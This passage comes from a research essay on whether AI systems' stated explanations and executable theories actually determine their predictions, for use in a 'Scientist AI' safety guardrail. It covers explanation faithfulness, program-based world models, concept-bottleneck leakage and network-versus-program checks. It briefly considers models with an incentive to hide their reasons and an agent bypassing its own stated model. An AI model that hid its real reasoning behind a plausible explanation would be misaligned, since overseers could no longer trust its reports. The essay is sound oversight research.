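A critic could point to an experiment in the same paper that replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The replacements had a gain of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. So a model with no access to the process being explained could provide roughly nine tenths of the gain. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remaining advantage, which was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points and appeared in all five families, and take it as evidence that models have some special knowledge of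 themselves. That seems reasonable, but it is a much smaller claim than the 35% might suggest.

The timing of explanations also suggests that how much an explanation helps a solver is a poor measure of whether it helped produce the answer. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between how well explanations written before and after the answer predicted the model's behaviour, and neither did Hong and Roth, even though only an explanation written before the answer can influence it. For the Qwen models, Mayne and colleagues found that the explanation addressed to the user helped solvers more than the chain of thought did, perhaps because it was much shorter.

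The gain also depends on the solver. By Mayne's figures, explanations removed about a third of the three weaker solvers' wrong guesses, but just under a quarter of the two stronger solvers'. Part of the gain came from correcting the solvers' tendency to assume that a changed record meant a changed answer. When the answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations and 12% to 20% with them.

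Averages also hide failures. The gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made solvers worse (a gain of −30%). The researchers acknowledge that an average may not give enough assurance where safety is critical, and that the models they tested had no clear incentive to hide their reasons. A guardrail would need to be reliable when a system did have such an incentive.

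The result may not extend beyond neat records and yes-or-no questions. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on unusual behaviour in response to open-ended prompts. Explanations from two ordinary Qwen models did not help any of the five solvers, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8.

Developers can train for this kind of score. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its written reasoning helps a simulator predict its answers to related questions. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained a model to predict how edits would change its behaviour, its explanations helped weak solvers and misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. If LawZero trained an Explainer to score well on re-derivation, it would need to hold some stronger solvers out of training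 for the final test.

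## Does writing the hypothesis as a program settle the matter?

Developers could use a program to make a prediction as well as check one. The hypothesis would then be an executable theory, a program whose output is the prediction, so nobody would need to test whether the hypothesis had influenced the prediction.

Suppose a gardener finds her grass wet in the morning and wants the probability that it rained overnight. Her theory has three lines:

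- It rains on a given night with probability 0.2.
- The sprinkler runs with probability 0.3, whether or not it rains.
- The grass is wet if it rained or the sprinkler ran.

The program goes through the four kinds of night:

| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | Wet |
| Yes | No | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | Wet |
| No | Yes | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | Wet |
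| No | No | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | Dry |

The grass is wet with probability 0.44, and rain accounts for 0.20 of that, so the program outputs 0.20 / 0.44, or about 0.45. If the gardener learns that the sprinkler runs more often and changes its probability to 0.6, the probability of wet grass rises to 0.68, and the output falls to 0.20 / 0.68, or about 0.29. Her edit must affect the output because the sprinkler's probability is one of the numbers the program multiplies. A network that displayed the same three lines beside its own estimate of 0.45 might still output 0.45 after the edit.

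The theory therefore has run-time influence by construction. It also has internal correspondence, because the program's steps are the theory's steps. But the theory can still be false. If a neighbour sometimes waters the lawn with a hose and the theory leaves this out, both 0.45 and 0.29 are wrong.

### Handing the calculation to a solver

Qing Lyu and colleagues brought this idea to language models in 2023 with a method called Faithful Chain-of-Thought. As *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes it, the model translates a question into a formal language, such as Python or the planning language PDDL, and a separate solver works out the answer from the translation. Because the solver carries out the reasoning that the model wrote, the method avoids the mistakes that GPT-4 and Claude 2 made when they applied their own rules to made-up words.

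*Logic-LM* (2023) describes a similar method for logic puzzles and claims that its reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". The answer always follows from the formal version of the problem, even if that version is wrong. The condition is needed only for the answer to follow from the user's original problem, because the model may have mistranslated it.

For example, the gardener might tell the model that her sprinkler runs on three nights in ten but never when it rains. If the model leaves out "never when it rains", the program still outputs 0.45. With the condition included, the grass is wet on half of all nights, and the answer is 0.20 / 0.50, or 0.40. The program computed 0.45 from a theory that the gardener doesn't hold. She could find the mistake by reading the program, which she couldn't do with a network's weights. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*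 (2026) still treats translation errors as a problem, and loosens the formal constraints when the solver can't reach a single answer.

### Worlds written as code

Other researchers have language models write programs that predict what will happen next in a game or another environment. WorldCoder, a 2024 system by Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, builds one Python program from its experience of an environment and revises that program when the program conflicts with what happened. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that WorldCoder doesn't call the language model to make predictions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) says WorldCoder can edit its code when it moves to a new environment instead of starting again.

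A single program becomes hard to write as the environment gets more complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, used hundreds of small programs instead, each covering one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". Every program gives probabilities for what it covers, and the system multiplies them together after raising each to a weight:

P(next observation) ∝ P₁^w₁ × P₂^w₂ × P₃^w₃ × …

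An optimiser fits the weights to the recorded play, and the system deletes programs whose weights are close to zero.

The prediction depends heavily on the weights. Suppose one program gives a probability of 0.9 that a lawn will be dry by noon, because the sun is out, and another gives 0.3, because the soil is clay. The combined probability is about 0.85 if their weights are 1 and 0.5, and about 0.62 if they are 1 and 2. A reader who had only the two programs couldn't tell which prediction to expect. With the weights she could calculate it, but she still wouldn't know why the clay program has a weight of 2, except that it fitted the data.

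Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the system on two Atari video games after a demonstration of less than a minute. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, skulls and keys, it predicted 31% of new frames exactly, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. It was the only method they tried that collected the key, though one of the others was a neural network with 20 million steps of practice. In Pong, the system lost by about 12 points on average, while WorldCoder lost by 17 and the neural network won by 17.

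WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge let the player fly around the map. WorldCoder's programs also sometimes included abilities that didn't exist, such as firing bullets. These hypotheses fully determined the predictions, but they were false.

Later systems loosen some of the early restrictions. Each law in *One Life to Learn* (2025) has a condition and an effect, and predicts only that effect. *CASSANDRA* (2026) criticises WorldCoder for assuming that nothing happens by chance, and PoE-World for handling only limited kinds of randomness. *CASSANDRA*'s own method uses a language model to propose which variables cause which.

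A system that contains a program may not use it for its predictions. In *ProDVI* (2026), a language model writes programs about an environment, and these only set the starting point for training a neural network. The system doesn't use the programs after that, so they have training influence, like the theories in Bengio's 2025 design, but no run-time influence, even though they are executable.

An agent can also bypass its own program. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had a coding agent play ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The agent wrote a Python model of each game and checked it against everything it had seen. A helper program then carried out the agent's plans one action at a time, compared each predicted screen with the real one, and stopped at the first mismatch. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved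 15 of the 25 public games. Rodionov instructed the agent in the prompt to use the helper, but it could also send actions straight to the game, so the Python model determined the predicted screens but not necessarily the agent's moves.

### Probabilities from stated factors

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, came closer to what a Scientist AI would do, because their system returns a probability for an everyday question. One of their examples is whether a government should build a charging station for electric cars at a certain place. The system works as follows:

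1. A language model lists factors that could matter, such as traffic and access to power, with the possible values of each. It sees only the general question and no details of any particular site.
2. The model judges 128 random combinations of values on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the system converts these words to numbers from 0% to 100%.
3. An optimiser finds a probability for each single value that best reproduces those judgements.
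4. For a particular site, the model decides which values the description implies, and a formula combines their probabilities.

With p₁, p₂ and so on for the probabilities attached to the values, the formula is:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × …) / (p₁ × p₂ × … + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …)

Suppose a busy road has a probability of 0.8, nearby power 0.7 and distant power 0.3. A site on a busy road gets 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or about 0.90, if power is nearby, and 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63, if it is distant. If the description doesn't mention power, the system weights the two cases equally and returns about 0.77. A planner who thinks traffic matters less can lower the 0.8 to 0.6, which lowers the result to about 0.58. Feng and colleagues intended people to make changes like this.

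They tested the probabilities against people's judgements on 350 pairs of details, asking which detail supported an outcome more strongly or whether the two were equal. With Llama 3.1, BIRD scored 0.59, where 1 is perfect. When the same model reasoned in words and then stated a probability, it scored 0.31, slightly below the 0.33 expected from guessing. On simple choices between two outcomes, BIRD's advantage was smaller and less consistent. With Llama 3.1, it was right on 92.3% of everyday questions, compared with 90.8% for written reasoning. With the older Llama 2, it did worse than written reasoning, at 89.0% compared with 93.8%.

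BIRD is more transparent than the mediated answer in Bengio's 2026 design because its final step is arithmetic, whereas the network in Bengio's design can still read the whole question when it makes the final estimate. But BIRD's language model still chooses the factors, supplies the judgements behind the numbers and matches the description to the factors. If it read "40,000 cars pass each day" and failed to match this to the busy road, the formula would correctly combine the wrong inputs. The 0.8 might also partly reflect an association between busy roads and wealthy districts that no factor mentions.

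The tests left out questions that the model couldn't match to any factor. Feng and colleagues suggest answering those with ordinary written reasoning, which wouldn't use the formula.

### Who chose the program?

A network that writes a theory can also influence the prediction by choosing one theory over another. For example, in a common approach to finding scientific equations, a language model proposes the form of an equation without values for its constants, and an ordinary optimiser then fits the constants to the data.

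Suppose the gardener measures the water on her lawn as 8, 6 and 4.5 units at the start and after one and two hours. Two short equations fit well:

water = 8 − 1.75 × hours

water = 8 × 0.75^hours

The first equation gives 8, 6.25 and 4.5, and the second fits exactly. After five hours, the first predicts −0.75 units, which is impossible, and the second predicts about 1.9. Each equation produces its own predictions by construction. If the gardener sees only one equation, she won't know that the language model could have proposed the other, or why it didn't. Bengio's approach would keep both and weight them, which helps if the search finds both.

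Checking a program against data may not reveal what is missing from it. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had language models write programs for small board games, and a planner used those programs to choose moves. This can work very well, as in Connect Four, where the program and planner beat the same language model playing directly by 29 games to 1.

He then added a tie-breaking rule to another game. The rule decided 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. A program without the rule could match every move in a sample of random games, and it was right at least 98% of the time in the positions the planner considered. Yet it scored 40.4% against an opponent with the full rules, while a player that also had the full rules scored 49.5%.

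If a rule matters in a fraction r of random games, then N random games all miss it with this probability:

P(miss) = (1 − r)^N

A sample of 40 random games would miss the tie-breaker 36% of the time, and a sample of 200 would miss it less than 1% of the time. If a rule mattered in one game in 1,000, a sample of 200 would miss it 82% of the time. The language model didn't add the missing rule even when it was shown more examples of it. Aguilar Martín concludes that the models he tested translated the rules they were given in words and did not infer new ones from play. His result comes from a game he designed to make this failure possible, and he found no such gap in small games with complete rules.

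A guardrail has the same problem, because the mechanism behind a rare disaster may hardly ever appear in ordinary records. A program that omitted the mechanism would still drive the estimate of harm, but the estimate would be far too low. An engineer who knew about the mechanism could at least read the program and notice the omission.

### What passes through a named concept

Many useful programs need a network to supply their inputs. PoE-World takes its inputs from an object detector, which the researchers had to adapt by hand for each game. In *Code World Model* (2026), code controls what happens in a simulated world, and the network, a learned video model, draws the result.

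Researchers have studied the danger of this arrangement in concept bottleneck models. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) explains that an encoder in such a model turns the input, usually an image, into scores for named concepts, and a classifier predicts the answer from those scores alone. For example, a model might identify a bird only from its wing colour and beak shape. The prediction depends on the concept scores, but those scores can contain information unrelated to the named concepts, which researchers call leakage. The design therefore doesn't guarantee that the concepts themselves drive the prediction.

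Suppose the gardener's program gets its probability of rain from a network that takes an evening photograph of her garden as input. She trains the network by running the program and correcting the network whenever the forecast of wet grass is wrong. On some evenings the neighbour's hose is lying on the lawn, and the grass is then wet 65% of the time. The program has no line for a hose, but the network can still improve the forecast by outputting a 0.5 probability of rain whenever the hose is in the photograph, since 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. The program runs exactly as written, but the hose changes its forecast by changing only the probability of rain.

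*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to recognise men in images of people and stores the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". The paper warns that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the predictions worse. Even a concept that the model usually gets right can leak.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested a model on artificial data in which the concepts contained no information about the answer. The model passed on its concepts as probabilities and was still highly accurate, which was possible only through leakage. The paper proposed rounding each concept to yes or no, but rounding alone would discard real uncertainty. If the network gives rain a probability of 0.2, rounding turns it into "no rain", and the gardener's program outputs 0.30 for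 wet grass instead of 0.44. The paper's method therefore runs the network many times with random parts switched off, rounds the concepts each time, and averages the answers. If rain comes out as "yes" in 20% of the runs, the average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. With this method, accuracy fell on the data where the concepts were useless, as it should.

The repair limits the information a score can carry, but a network trained through the program could still report "rain" in half of its runs whenever it saw the hose. The gardener would do better to train it only on records of whether it had rained. The mediated answers of the 2026 Scientist AI have a similar weakness. They use statements sampled as true or false, which resembles rounding, but the sampling probability could still reflect something the statement doesn't mention. Training would correct this only where the records provide evidence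 about the statement.

Measuring leakage is also difficult. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information about the answer that the probabilities contain and the rounded concepts don't:

leakage = H(answer | rounded concepts) − H(answer | rounded concepts, probabilities)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty. This definition would count some legitimate information as leakage. If the network correctly gives rain a probability of 0.1 one evening and 0.4 the next, both round to "no rain", but the grass is more likely to be wet after the second evening.

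Comparing the concepts with their true values avoids that problem but creates others. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports how much more information each predicted concept carried about the answer than its true value did, for four kinds of model. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and one designed to represent uncertainty scored 0.108. A third kind scored only 0.002, which looks excellent on its own, but this model predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so the concepts had nothing to leak. The figures come from a single training run.

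Leakage has defenders. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about the answer from leakage about other concepts. The gardener's forecast is better when the network leaks information about the hose, but a separate line for the hose would be much better for someone who wants to know why the grass will be wet.

### A program that nobody can read

A neural network is a program, so someone could print its weights as a long list of numbers followed by instructions to multiply and add. This "theory" would pass every intervention test, and a solver with enough computing power could derive every prediction from it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues allowed something close to this as a last resort, but they expected the preference for short theories to make it rare.

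The answer depends on the amount of data. A small network with a million parameters of 8 bits each takes 8 million bits to write down. If it encodes each record in half a bit less than a one-page theory does, it has the higher posterior weight once there are more than about 16 million records, which isn't many for weather stations or hospital systems.

The difference between the gardener's three lines and a million parameters is one of degree. PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines, while WorldCoder's has fewer than 100 and is much less accurate. A person can read and understand any one of PoE-World's small programs, but would probably struggle to predict what happens when dozens of them apply at once with different weights. Making a theory executable guarantees that it produces the prediction, but the program must also be short and divided into parts for a person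 to find the line to dispute.

### What programs cost

The gardener's program had four cases to consider. With 30 causes, each present or absent, it would have about a billion, which is why exact inference is often intractable. A program can instead simulate many nights and count how often it rained on those with wet grass. Of 1,000 simulated nights, about 440 would have wet grass and about 200 of those would have rain, so the estimate would again be close to 0.45, with a standard error of about 0.02, and the program would still produce it. But if the evidence occurred on only one night in a million, the same precision would take about 440 million simulated nights.

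Someone also has to write a separate program for each subject. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) lists this as a drawback of world models written as code. People can check and reuse these models, but each one applies to a single environment.

On some tasks, direct prediction is also more accurate. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles where a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. They trained one copy of a small Llama model to write programs and another to output the final grid directly. For the first model, they tried up to 20,000 programs per puzzle and kept those that reproduced all the examples.

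Programs solved 38% of the puzzles and direct prediction solved 43%. Both models had learned from similar problems, yet they tended to solve different puzzles. Programs were better at counting, for instance, and direct prediction was better at judging whether a shape was more horizontal than vertical. A combined system that used a program if one fitted the examples, and otherwise answered directly, solved 56.75%, close to the average person's 60.2%. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) similarly reports that, among that year's competitors, the best systems using either method alone reached about 40% and all the top scores came from combining the two.

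A user of the combined system would want to know whether her answer came from a program or was given directly, because a direct answer came with no hypothesis. About 9% of the programs that fitted the examples still gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

These scores are two years old, and more capable models have changed the comparison. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) compared four versions of his earlier ARC-AGI-3 agent to test its parts separately. The first version described its hypothesis about each game in words. The second had to maintain the hypothesis as a program, and the third was also prompted to simplify that program. The fourth received the same prompts, but its program also had to reproduce every recorded screen exactly, and it was given tools to check this. All four could run code at any time.

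Requiring a program did not by itself improve the results. With GPT-5.5, at both levels of reasoning effort, the version that used words did better than the one that merely had to maintain a program. The version with exact checking came first in every comparison, sometimes narrowly, and used far more computing. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, even the version that used words completed every public level, with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Rodionov ran each combination in the main study only once per game, and the public games are older than GPT-5.6 Sol, so he doesn't claim the result would hold on unseen games.

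For a developer who only wants good play, then, a hypothesis written in words may soon be enough. But unlike a program, it doesn't guarantee that the agent chooses its moves using the rules it states. The earlier models used something else when they answered grid puzzles better than their stated rules allowed.

### Measuring the network against the program

A Scientist AI could run the program where feasible, use the network elsewhere, and report how much their answers differ on questions that both can answer. This seems the most practical compromise, provided the developers choose those questions carefully.

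Suppose the gardener's network answers the same two questions as her program:

| Probability that the sprinkler runs | Program's answer | Network's answer | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.15 |

The second row shows that the network hardly responds to the sprinkler. The first row alone would suggest that it follows the theory closely, so a useful report has to include versions of the theory with altered lines as well as the version the system believes.

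For a guardrail, subtracting one probability from the other can hide a serious disagreement between them. If the program puts the chance of a blackout at 0.010 and the network puts it at 0.001, the difference is only 0.009, but the network's estimate is a tenth of the program's. Reporting the ratio as well would show this.

A difference between the network's estimate and the program's doesn't show which is wrong. The network may have learned about the neighbour's hose from real records, in which case its estimate is better. The gardener would then learn that something outside the stated theory had moved the estimate, and by how much, and she could look for the line missing from the program. Until she found it, a cautious guardrail could use whichever estimate of harm was higher.

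If there is no program, developers can compare the network's direct answer with its mediated answer, as *Latent Coherence* does with today's language models. This takes less work, but it compares the network only with itself, so both answers could share the same mistake. A program that runs without the network provides an independent reference.

Random questions may also miss the departures that matter. If the network departs badly from the program on one question in 1,000, a check of 500 random questions has a 61% chance of finding nothing. Aguilar Martín describes a game in which a faulty program passed a test on 2,000 random play-throughs without error and then lost every game. When he replaced one of the 2,000 with a game by a strong player, the test revealed the fault. Guardrail developers could similarly take their questions from actions that capable agents have proposed, especially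 those close to the limit for blocking.

The network can be compared with the program only on questions small enough for the program to answer. A network that stays within 0.02 of the program's answers when there are ten possible causes might differ much more when there are a thousand, and nobody could run the program to check.
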